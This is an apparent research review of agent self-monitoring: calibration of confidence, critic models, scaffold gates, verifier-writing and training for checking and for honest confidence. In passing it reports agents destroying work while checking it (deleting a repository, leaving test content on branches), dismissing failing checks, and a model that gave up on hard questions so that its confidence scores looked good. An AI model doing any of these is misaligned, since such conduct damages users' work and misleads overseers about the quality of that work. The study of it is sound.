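The estimates made during the work fell steadily in successful runs as well as failed ones, so a fall alone does not show that an agent was recognising trouble. Confidence dropped in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. The average for runs that would succeed stayed within five points of the average for runs that would fail. Claude's estimates fell more in its successes (46 points) than in its failures (38 points).

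The fall in confidence still improved calibration for a while. GPT's calibration error went from 0.32 to 0.19 because its confidence had started far above its true success rate, so any drop brought the two closer. Its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so a supervisor who stopped runs when confidence fell would have stopped good runs almost as often as bad ones. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but the change in its confidence over a run was not significantly related to the outcome.

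This may be partly because an unfinished repair always has something missing. The assessors were also instructed to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion, which could lower any estimate. Claude's average estimate then rose from 17% three quarters of the way through to 61% once the assessor saw a patch and received a different prompt. By contrast, the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested grew more confident as they worked, but in that study the model doing the repair gave the estimates itself.

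#### Asking for bugs, and rescaling

Telling the assessor to find bugs before estimating success lowered all three models' estimates. The share of failed repairs that received at least 70% confidence fell from 72% to 45%. The assessor also took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

Lower estimates are better on average when most repairs fail, so the improvement could come from general pessimism. To find out, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the prompt lowered confidence in good patches and in bad ones. For GPT, the drop was 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the prompt lowered its confidence without making it better at telling good patches from bad ones. The drops were 5 and 18 points for Gemini, and 8 and 16 for Claude, which suggests that these two models found some real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant.

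This is why simple rescaling did better for GPT. Platt scaling can lower all the estimates to match past results, while the bug-finding prompt lowered them by an arbitrary amount, to an average of 61%. The calibration error was 0.30 with the prompt and 0.01 after rescaling. Neither helped separate GPT's good patches from its bad ones. For Claude, the prompt may be worth using because it raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, which rescaling can't change.

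A correction can also stop helping within a single run. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) fitted a correction to the confidence three models reported before retrieving any evidence. The correction improved calibration through the first two retrieval steps, but at the third it increased calibration error for all three models, by 1.8 to 7.6 points.

### Confidence computed from the whole trajectory

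Another approach is to compute confidence from the record of the run instead of asking the model for it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* introduces a method for this called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The method takes the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, across every step of a run, and summarizes these values in 48 numbers. The numbers describe how the probabilities change from one step to the next, how much they vary within a step, what they are like at the first and last steps, and how long the run is.

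A logistic regression then turns the 48 numbers into an estimate of the chance of success. The researchers fit it to past runs with known outcomes. The When2Tool probe also used a logistic regression, but its inputs were internal activations, while the inputs here are the probabilities the model assigned to what it wrote. The table compares a version that keeps only the most useful features with the agent's own stated confidence.

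| Benchmark | Stated confidence: ECE | Calibrator: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Calibrator: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the first two benchmarks, the calibrator separated successes from failures noticeably better than the agent did, so the token probabilities contain information that the stated confidence leaves out. On Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all of the gain was in calibration, and the calibrator seems mostly to have learned that the agents usually fail. As with the When2Tool probe, the comparison somewhat favors the calibrator, because the model had no past results to learn from.

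The signs of trouble a calibrator learns on one set of tasks can carry over to another even when the expected success rate does not. A calibrator fitted to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted to that benchmark directly (AUROC 0.645 and 0.644), but its calibration error was much higher (0.504 compared with 0.031). Calibration carried over better to GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for assistants, from a calibrator fitted to seven other datasets at once. Its calibration error was 0.118, slightly better than the 0.142 from fitting to GAIA itself, though it ranked the runs less well (AUROC 0.647 compared with 0.686).

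It is unclear whether this number is the model's confidence or the calibrator's. The model supplies most of the information, because the probabilities come from its weights. But the calibrator's settings come from a record of outcomes that the model doesn't have. The model also never receives the result, so it can report 95% on a run that the calibrator puts at 20%. A plain-language summary of *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, published with the paper at the ICML conference in 2026, compares the method to checking a student's work instead of grading only the final result, a comparison in which the confidence belongs to the teacher.

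Mao (2026) points out in *Thesis Proposal* that a tool's output carries no token probabilities, because the model did not write it. A false search result therefore affects the agent's confidence score only through what the model writes next. If the model believes the result, it may write very confidently, and the score will probably rise. Mao proposes estimating what kind of result the model expects before each call and lowering the score when the tool returns something else. But the proposal sorts results into coarse types such as success, partial result, error and no response. A wrong but plausible value, the kind of result agents have the most trouble with, would count as a success.

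If an agent is defined as a model running inside a scaffold, whether a calibrator's confidence score is part of the agent's self-monitoring depends on where the calibrator runs. The score is part of it if the scaffold computes the score and sends the agent back to work when it is low, even though the model would state a different figure. If the score appears only on a supervisor's screen, it is the supervisor's estimate of the agent. The calculation is the same in both cases, and a test of what the bare model reports would not detect the score in either.

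## What changes when the checking is built into the scaffold?

The programmer who writes a scaffold can decide when the agent checks its work instead of leaving that to the model. In the hotel example, the opening prompt could include an instruction to run any code the model changes. The scaffold could repeat that reminder each time the model edits the booking function, or reject its first attempt to finish and require it to test more dates. It could also send the patch to a second model, the critic, and return the critic's findings to the first model.

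In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared 17 designs of these four kinds with a plain agent. They used seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. On average, the plain agent solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table gives the range of average gains for each kind of design, in percentage points.

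| Where the check comes in | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12 |
| Gate when the agent tries to finish | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.76 if the gate rejects the work |
| Review by a separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25 |

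Critics gave the largest and most consistent gains, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the plain agent's cost on Terminal-Bench and at most 1.04 times on SWE-bench. They were cheap partly because the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, whose output price is less than a quarter of that of the most expensive coding models in the study. The critic started with no memory of the work. It received the task and the changes, plus the whole trajectory in two designs. It could run commands in the agent's workspace but was not permitted to alter the deliverable.

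In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. Without a critic, it ran 39 tests of its own, which all passed, but it failed the hidden test because its pattern worked only when the address came before the date. In a run with a critic, MiniMax again declared the job finished. The critic then tried a line with the date first, and the pattern missed it. MiniMax fixed the pattern and passed.

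The gates that rejected work did so without examining it. When the model first tried to stop, the scaffold always told it that "an automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete". Agents then typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs, which explains the cost. In another run, MiniMax also found its date error after this message, so an unfounded rejection can also prompt a useful search.

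The smaller gains in the table may be chance. Each average covers roughly 600 runs, and by a rough calculation, chance could shift it by two or three points. The critics' gains on Terminal-Bench are therefore fairly secure, but it is unclear whether opening instructions help. The gap was wider when human raters judged the results of 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as building a playable game. They preferred the critics' versions to the plain agent's by a net 13 to 24 points, while opening instructions made the results slightly less popular.

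### The same check helps one model and hurts another

The effect varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. A gate that prompted agents to run and check their work raised Qwen3.8-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 12.0 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. An instruction added to the user's request raised GLM-5.2's score by 6.0 points and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's by 8.3. The effect can also vary by task. The same system-prompt instruction raised Qwen3.8-Max's score by 8.0 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered it by 2.3 on SWE-bench.

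Each of these figures comes from fewer than a hundred runs, so a single run shifts it by more than a percentage point. With 119 pairings of design and model on each benchmark, some large differences will arise by chance. But the trajectories show at least one way an extra check does real damage, which is by altering the thing it tests. One task was to set up a server that publishes two branches of a project as web pages. When told to recheck its work, Kimi pushed test content to both branches and left it there, so a server that had probably been working failed the hidden test. Qwen3.7-Max, told to run what it had built, deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the script that published the pages.

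Kimi's results also distinguish finding faults from repairing them. None of the thirteen designs in which the model checked its own work raised Kimi's score by more than 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench or 5.7 on SWE-bench. The four critics raised its SWE-bench score by 13.8 to 20.7 points. Kimi could evidently repair many of its faults once another model had pointed them out, but asking it to check its own work did little to help it find them. A second round of review raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% on Terminal-Bench but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

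### Checking after each edit and checking at the end

The same study found that a recognisable check followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that agents check nearly all their complete solutions, because that finding counts solutions rather than editing turns. If an agent edits the booking code in ten turns and runs a test only after the last one, it has checked its only finished solution but just one edit in ten.

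The lower figure is also a strict count. It leaves out commands that the researchers' software did not recognise as checks, and checks that the model ran in the same turn as the edit. Including the same-turn checks raises the range to 7.3–16.5%. The two studies also used different scaffolds and mostly different models, so their numbers would not match exactly anyway. Together, the studies suggest that agents usually save their checking for the end.

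A scaffold can easily change this habit. When it sent a reminder after an edit, a recognised check followed within two turns 58% to 72% of the time, and a command of some kind followed at least 90% of the time. The solve rate rose by only a few points, because a prompt to check doesn't specify what to look for. After a reminder, Kimi confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked the forbidden word changes it had made. DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its rewritten database query returned the right rows, but the query was still too slow to pass.

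### How much the scaffold affects the choice of check

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how much a scaffold can change the quality of the checks a model writes. They had the same model, GLM-5.2, write verifiers in seven existing scaffolds and in their own, also called Veritas. Each verifier was a program that judged other agents' attempts at a task as pass or fail, and GLM-5.2 wrote it before seeing any of those attempts. The researchers excluded tasks on which the benchmark's official verifier was unreliable, then compared the GLM-5.2 verifiers' verdicts with the official ones.

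Their measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a verifier agrees with the official verdict 80% of the time, and each passes half the attempts, then $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. A missing verdict counted as a wrong one.

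| Scaffold, all running GLM-5.2 | τ²-bench (customer service) | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Terminus 2 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| Pi | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Hermes | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| OpenCode | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Codex CLI | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Claude Code | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Veritas | 0.79 | 0.47 |

With the weights fixed, agreement on customer-service tasks ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 across the seven existing scaffolds. Judgement doesn't explain all of that range, because scores can also be low when the model fails to deliver a working verifier. On Terminal-Bench, verifiers written in Pi scored higher than those from any other scaffold when they gave a verdict (0.67), but 67 of the 189 attempts got no verdict. On the customer-service tasks, GLM-5.2 delivered a verifier every time in OpenCode, Codex CLI and Claude Code, so the range across those three, from 0.56 to 0.73, comes from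 judgement alone. This narrower range is probably a fairer estimate of how much a scaffold changes what a model decides to check, though each configuration was run only once.

Veritas is OpenCode with three additions for the model: a description of the evidence the verifier will see, a searchable library of rules that tasks tend to leave unstated, and nine principles for writing verifiers, such as making each check as loose as possible while still separating correct work from incorrect work. In one customer-service task, plain OpenCode's verifier passed an agent that had never recorded an identity check, because a date of birth appeared somewhere in the conversation. The Veritas verifier found no record of the check in the database and failed the agent.

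The additions work only in combination. Without the nine principles, agreement on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, far below plain OpenCode. The model had more rules to draw on and wrote more checks, many of which rejected correct work. Agents writing verifiers for *VerifierBench* also rejected correct work, and even the full Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. The additions also don't always help. They raised Claude Code's agreement from 0.24 to 0.59 on Terminal-Bench but lowered it slightly on customer service. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, plain Codex CLI beat Veritas on three of the five benchmarks where the researchers could compare them and tied with it on the other two.

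These verifiers judged other agents' attempts, many of them artificial, such as an empty run or a reference solution with one line missing. The results therefore concern only one step of self-monitoring, choosing the check, and a model may well choose worse checks for its own work.

### When the author grades its own checks

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on checking that is built into the scaffold. The Vestrum system improves an existing scaffold by studying failed runs, trying changes and keeping those that help. The researchers published a record of every self-check it tried, including the ones it dropped.

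For Terminal-Bench, it modified Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5. One change had the agent write and grade a check for each requirement, which improved results on two tasks, worsened them on others and almost doubled the cost. Another had the agent write tests before making its fix, which gave the same results as plain Claude Code at 1.3 times the cost. The explanation in the development record is that "the author cannot grade its own adversary". The agent copied the logic of its fix into its checks, used the code's own formula to produce the expected answer, or dismissed failing checks as faulty.

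Auditing every finished answer did worse. One auditor rewrote 82 of 120 answers to questions about long agent trajectories, which corrected five but made nine wrong. Another auditor changed 22 answers to questions about long conversations, improving two and making six worse. In three of those six, the auditor replaced a correct answer with a statement that the matter couldn't be confirmed.

The checks that Vestrum kept came earlier and compared an intermediate result with recorded evidence. One check compared notes the agent wrote to its memory with their sources, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. Switching off two of these early checks in the final tests lowered the score from 70.8 to 64.1 on one benchmark and from 75.1% to 73.2% on another. Each drop was about half of Vestrum's gain over the original scaffold. The evidence for the early check kept for Terminal-Bench is much weaker.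 It blocked the first edit until the agent had written a test, but a procedure in the same scaffold already included that step, so the check never blocked an edit in development.

These results seem to conflict with the success of critics that reviewed finished work. One difference is that the auditors on those question sets reread records and rewrote answers themselves, while the critics mostly ran the work and returned a failing case for the author to investigate. Vestrum also tried an auditor that could run code. It raised the score on one task from at most 11 of 15 checks to between 13 and 15, but showed no clear gain across six tasks and used 3.2 times as many tokens. Vestrum learned from ten or fewer development tasks in each setting, so it could easily have dropped a kind of review that would have helped on a larger set.

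### Do author and critic share blind spots?

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns companies against calling the same model again as a critic. It argues that an author and a reviewer from one model family share their training and so miss the same things, which makes them "two samples from the same prior".

A formula shows how much this would matter. Let $m_a$ be the share of errors that the author's own checks miss, $m_r$ the share that the reviewer misses, and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

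$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = m_a m_r + \rho\sqrt{m_a(1-m_a)\,m_r(1-m_r)}$$

Suppose the agent and the reviewer each miss 40% of errors, about the rate at which wrong solutions got through the agents' first checks in the ten-agent study. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors survive both checks, and if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 28% do. With a perfect correlation, 40% survive because the reviewer misses every error the agent missed.

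In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured how often two reviewers find the same errors, using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. When two fresh sessions of the same model reviewed them, 52% of the errors found by either session were found by both. For pairs of different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Each session of the same model therefore still found errors that the other missed, and different models were far from independent.

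One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The difference may be due to GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than to mixing models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also could not verify that the records of Claude's reviews were unedited model output, and dropped one run for that reason. A more serious limit is that the errors were planted rather than made by Claude, so the experiment can't show whether Claude overlooks the kind of mistake it tends to make.

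*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies natural errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 competitive programming problems. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and returned either the same program or a corrected one.

| Author | Solved alone | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
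| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts overall when it reviewed them, fixing 21 and breaking 6. Some of those fixes may have come more from a second attempt than from finding a fault, since the reviewer could write a whole new program. It was not a useful reviewer of Claude's drafts, fixing 3 and breaking 13. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it had different weights from the model that wrote the draft. Even the best pairing, with Claude reviewing GPT-5.5, solved slightly fewer problems than Claude did alone.

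The Terminal-Bench experiments also give no sign that a critic from the same model family is useless. The critic was a Qwen model, so if a shared family were the main obstacle, the two Qwen models whose work it reviewed should have gained the least. They gained the most of the seven, about 15 and 10 points on average across the four critic designs. This is weak evidence, because the same two models gained only about 1 and 4 points on SWE-bench.

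Shared blind spots exist, and they are easiest to see when one model attempts the same task many times. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) collected ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of several hundred banking, law and consulting tasks. When all ten attempts agreed on a claim, it was wrong 34% of the time. A critic with the same weights would probably have accepted most of these wrong claims if it judged them without new evidence. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the correct answer for 74% of the disputed claims, but choosing the most common answer would have been right only 47% of the time.

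The scaffold tries to improve a model's results without changing its weights by giving different jobs to fresh calls to the model. One call finds claims on which the attempts differ and checks them against the source files. A second tries to refute the claims on which all the attempts agree. A third weighs the findings, picks the best attempt and plans any corrections. Over five benchmarks, this raised Opus 4.8's average score from 49.6 for a single attempt to 56.1, with no help from another model. When the scaffold could only choose an attempt and not correct it, the score was 53.7. The model chose attempts that scored 51.6 when it had the same files and tools but not this procedure. Access to the evidence therefore accounted for about half of the gain from choosing among attempts, and the procedure accounted for the rest.

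The procedure helps least when the attempts share the same error. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, choosing among the attempts gained 6.1 points where they disagreed and 0.6 where they all gave the same answer. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because choosing among ten identical answers can't gain much. But the call meant to challenge the shared claims also tended to stop too soon. In about 70% of the shared errors it left uncorrected, it had confirmed that an intermediate result was correct but hadn't checked the later step that contained the error.

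Zhang, Han and colleagues reduced this problem by changing the scaffold's text. They let the model study graded failures and write its own list of things to check from scratch. On new tasks of the same kind, the list raised the score by 11.0 points. Lists written separately for two benchmarks both included a warning that a recalculation does not confirm other attempts just by matching them. The model could write and follow this advice with no change to its weights, but only after a grader had shown it where it went wrong. The advice was stored in a file that a later model could also use.

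### Checks that run with no model present

In all these designs, a model is still there to read the result. But sometimes an agent writes a program that then runs without it, as the hotel's booking function does every night. If the program starts to miscount, the agent can be called back only if a check inside the program detects the error or somebody complains.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied this situation in five settings: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo; the survival game Craftax; a simulated web service that has to add and remove servers as demand changes; and AppWorld, a suite of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report. In each setting, an agent improved a program over many trials, under instructions to write down what the program's rules relied on and attach a check to each of these assumptions. The researchers then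 changed the environment in ways that left the task possible, and counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half of its earlier performance.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote most of the programs. The programs' own checks missed 52% of the failures in Seaquest, 55% in Kangaroo, 64% for the web service and 89% in AppWorld. They caught every failure only in Craftax, where there were just eight.

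A sensible check can miss a total failure if the event it tests never happens. In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine to rescue divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached another one, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero, and the check raised no alarms.

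The agents could have fixed most of these failures. When Codex was called back without being told what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the web service and all 55 in AppWorld. Detecting the failures wasn't especially hard either. In the two arcade games and the web service, a simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7% to 9% of them. When Codex was later given unlabelled recordings of its Seaquest programs, it reported a change in the game in all 120 recordings of failures and in none of the recordings from the unchanged game.

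In replayed ten-day deployments where the game changed before the fourth day, the failing Seaquest programs kept 35% of their normal value if nothing called the agent. They kept 46% if their own checks decided when to call it, and 86% if it was called on the day of the change. With the same checks, replacing Codex with a hypothetical agent that always repaired the program perfectly added one percentage point to the 46%.

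#### One added paragraph

Cao and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions for new sessions, explaining that the program would run alone in a world that might change and that only a broken assumption could call the agent back. The share of failures that Codex's checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. The researchers had predicted that most of the problem would remain. The estimates are imprecise because a few kinds of change caused most of the failures, but the 95% intervals in Seaquest don't overlap (37% to 93% without the paragraph, 0% to 21% with it). False alarms rose from 6% to 10% of games in which nothing had changed.

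All 16 of the new Seaquest programs included a check that rescues kept happening within some time limit, and none of the 16 written without the paragraph did. Without those checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of the failures, as many as the old ones. AppWorld doesn't show a program whether its report is right, so there Codex wrote checks that obtained the same information in two ways and compared the answers. The booking function could do the same by counting the nights one calendar day at a time and comparing the total with its formula's result. The two totals would differ for a stay from 28 February to 1 March 2028.

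The paragraph explained a purpose, but it also told the agent to write assumptions that would fail whenever the program could no longer achieve its mission, which is close to asking for a progress check. The original AppWorld instructions had already said that nobody checks the report and that a failed assumption raises an alarm, so Codex's improvement shouldn't be attributed simply to learning that alarms matter. The scaffold supplied a better description of what to detect, and Codex worked out how to detect it in two quite different settings. In Seaquest, a vaguer request for broad coverage produced monitors that missed nothing but raised the alarm in 99.8% of normal games.

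The same paragraph barely helped three open models. In AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B missed 84% of its failures with the paragraph and 94% without it, Mistral-Medium-3.5 missed 87% with it and 51% without, and gemma-4-31B missed 100% with it and 86% without. Mistral's 51% is misleadingly low because half of its programs raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything was wrong. The open models could usually repair these programs when called, but they were worse at recognising that something had changed. Qwen recognised it in only 62% of the recordings of failing days, Mistral in 50% and gemma in 10%, while Codex recognised it in all of them.

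The ability to write a good alarm therefore has to be in the weights before a scaffold can call on it, and having it there is not enough. The interaction formula used earlier to divide a gain between model and tests makes this exact. Written as shares of AppWorld failures caught, the results are:

| Failures caught in AppWorld | Standard instructions | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 16% |
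| Codex | 5% | 100% |

Starting from Qwen with standard instructions, switching to Codex alone loses 1 point, and adding the paragraph alone gains 10. Doing both gains 94, so the interaction is 94 + 1 − 10 = 85 points. This figure is approximate because the programs did not all fail in the same cases, but nearly all of the gain requires both changes. Someone who compared the two models only under the standard instructions would have concluded that they were equally bad at noticing their failures.

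## Can training move tool-based checking into the weights?

The paragraph that helped Codex write good alarms did little for the open models, which seemed to lack the ability it relied on. A developer could try to add that ability by training, but training an agent to check its work can have three aims. It could make the hotel's agent better at using a test runner, so that it tries 29 February and reads the failure correctly. It could make the agent's stated confidence more accurate after a test has run. Or it could teach the model to find the February fault by reading the code, which would make the test runner unnecessary and is the only one of the three that would move the check itself into the weights.

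### Learning to check from one's own mistakes

Luo and colleagues saw a flaw in teaching checking by having a weaker model, the student, imitate complete runs by a stronger one, the teacher. The runs show checks of the teacher's solutions, but the student will have to check its own, which contain different errors.

In their method, the student works on a task until it has a complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment, with the same history and a temporary instruction to check the solution, repair any fault and check again. The researchers keep only the runs that end in success, delete the instruction, and train the student to reproduce the teacher's part, with the student's own part as context. If the student's solution was already right, the run still shows how to check it and when to stop.

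Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models this way, each on about 7,500 runs. For comparison, they trained the same models on complete teacher runs of the same tasks.

| Student | Training | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| | Complete teacher runs | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| | Teacher's checking and repair only | 36.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 46.4% | 70.5% |
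| | Complete teacher runs | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| | Teacher's checking and repair only | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 38.2% | 65.7% |
| | Complete teacher runs | 45.3% | 53.5% |
| | Teacher's checking and repair only | 49.8% | 70.0% |

Training models only on checking and repair raised their Terminal-Bench scores by 9.7 to 16.9 points. The SWE-bench results are also relevant to whether the skill stays with the weights, because those agents ran in a different scaffold, OpenHands. Two of the models gained 2.2 and 4.3 points, and the smallest model lost 2.2. The benefit was much smaller than on Terminal-Bench, but both the tasks and the scaffold changed, and either could be the reason.

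The training covered only the steps after a first solution, but the agents' first solutions also improved, by an average of 5.5 points. The gain from those later steps grew by 7.2 points. After subtracting the right solutions they spoiled, the agents corrected the equivalent of about 24% of their wrong first solutions before training and about 35% afterwards. These figures don't show whether the agents noticed more errors or just became better at fixing them.

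To test whether it matters which model made the mistakes, the researchers trained the 9B model on four sets of runs that differed only in which model wrote the first solution. It scored 33.3% after training on its own solutions, 31.5% and 31.8% on those from the two larger Qwen models, and 29.2% on the teacher's. This order fits their explanation, but scores varied by up to five points between runs of the same setting.

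On tasks that every version could solve, the trained agents made 1.5% to 17.1% fewer tool calls than the originals and wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. Some of the checking may have moved from the terminal into the model's reasoning, but the models still had a terminal in every evaluation.

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning instead of a teacher. Its 32-billion-parameter model writes a program and then tests for it, a Python interpreter runs them, and the model revises both. The reward for a set of tests is based on the share that a correct reference program passes. The reward for a revised program is based on how much it improves on the last one, and the tests that preceded it share that reward. Programs get no reward for how well the tests score, so the model can't increase its reward by writing trivial code that is easy to test.

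During training, the share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The model had become much better at working out expected answers, which is part of choosing a check. But a valid test can still be useless, like the hotel agent's January test, which exposed nothing.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model's first programs were right 36.9% of the time. This rose to 39.5% after three rounds of testing and revision, the most it had practised in training, and to 42.4% after 19 rounds. A model with the same starting weights, but trained without tools or tests, solved 36.5%. So training had put the skill of testing into the weights, but the skill gave almost no advantage until the model ran code in the interpreter.

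This is compatible with the better first solutions that Luo and colleagues found, because they compared their students with untrained models, and a first solution on Terminal-Bench already depends on many commands and their results. Jin and colleagues also found that rewarding the tests separately made little difference. With a different starting model, the score was 38.0% with those rewards, 37.5% with a reward for the final program alone, and 33.9% after training without the loop. Most of the improvement seems to have come from practice at testing and revising.

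### A reward for honest confidence

An agent can use its tools well and still report the wrong confidence afterwards. Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study found a small model more confident in its wrong answers when it could search, tried to correct this with reinforcement learning. Their prompt requires a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, which the reward formulas express as a number $q$ between 0 and 1. In the simplest reward they tested, a right answer earns one point and the agent loses the squared error used in the Brier score. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one,

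$$R_{\text{plain}} = y - (q-y)^2$$

A right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0. A wrong answer at zero confidence also earns 0. If an agent's chance of being right is $p$ and it says so honestly, its expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] - (1-p)p^2 = p^2$$

When the model has a 10% chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt therefore scores 0.01 on average. Writing nonsense and admitting it scores 0, so the model has little reason to try.

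The 3-billion-parameter model seems to have learned to tell which of its answers are wrong by no longer trying to get them right. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% after ordinary training for accuracy, while its calibration error was 0.09 rather than 0.53 and its AUROC was 0.94 rather than 0.60. Judged on confidence alone, the model would look like one of the most self-aware agents in this literature. But the figures almost exactly fit an agent that gave full confidence to about 31% of its answers, most of them right, and zero confidence to the rest, all of them wrong.

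Xuan and colleagues' own reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. To see whether the reward also favours honesty, take the expected reward for an agent with chance $p$ of being right:

$$E(q) = p\left(1+\beta_1\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]\right) - (1-p)\beta_2 q^2$$

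Its slope is

$$\frac{dE}{dq} = 2p\beta_1(1-q) - 2(1-p)\beta_2 q$$

The slope falls steadily as $q$ rises, so the point where it reaches zero is the maximum:

$$q^* = \frac{p\beta_1}{p\beta_1+(1-p)\beta_2}$$

When $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, $q^* = p$, so the agent does best by stating its true chance. When $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, an agent with a 50% chance does best by saying 67%. Xuan and colleagues require only that both coefficients be positive, which does not guarantee honesty.

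With equal coefficients, the expected reward for honesty is $p + \beta p^2$, so even a 10% chance is worth more than 0.1. The formula can then also be written as

$$R = (1+\beta)\left[y - \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}(q-y)^2\right]$$

This is the plain reward with a smaller penalty, multiplied by a constant. The constant hardly matters, because the training algorithm rescales the rewards for each question. The researchers also tested the plain reward with its penalty cut to a third, which matches $\beta = 1/2$. On Natural Questions, the 3B model did about as well with it (44.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.307) as with the new reward (45.5% and 0.303). The smaller penalty is probably what protects accuracy, and the new reward's special form may add little.

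The table compares agents trained for accuracy alone with agents trained on the new reward. Their training data included Natural Questions but not SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 43.1% → 45.5% | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.600 → 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQA-verified | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
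| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 61.1% → 69.3% | 0.363 → 0.238 | 0.563 → 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA-verified | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 45.7% → 45.5% | 0.452 → 0.272 | 0.634 → 0.724 |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA-verified | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 |

Calibration improved everywhere with almost no loss of accuracy. A scaffold might have improved it as much with Platt scaling, which nearly eliminated the GPT reviewer's calibration error in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Xuan and colleagues compared their training with a rescaling method, but they fixed its strength in advance instead of fitting it to past results. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the weights learned something, because rescaling can't produce it.

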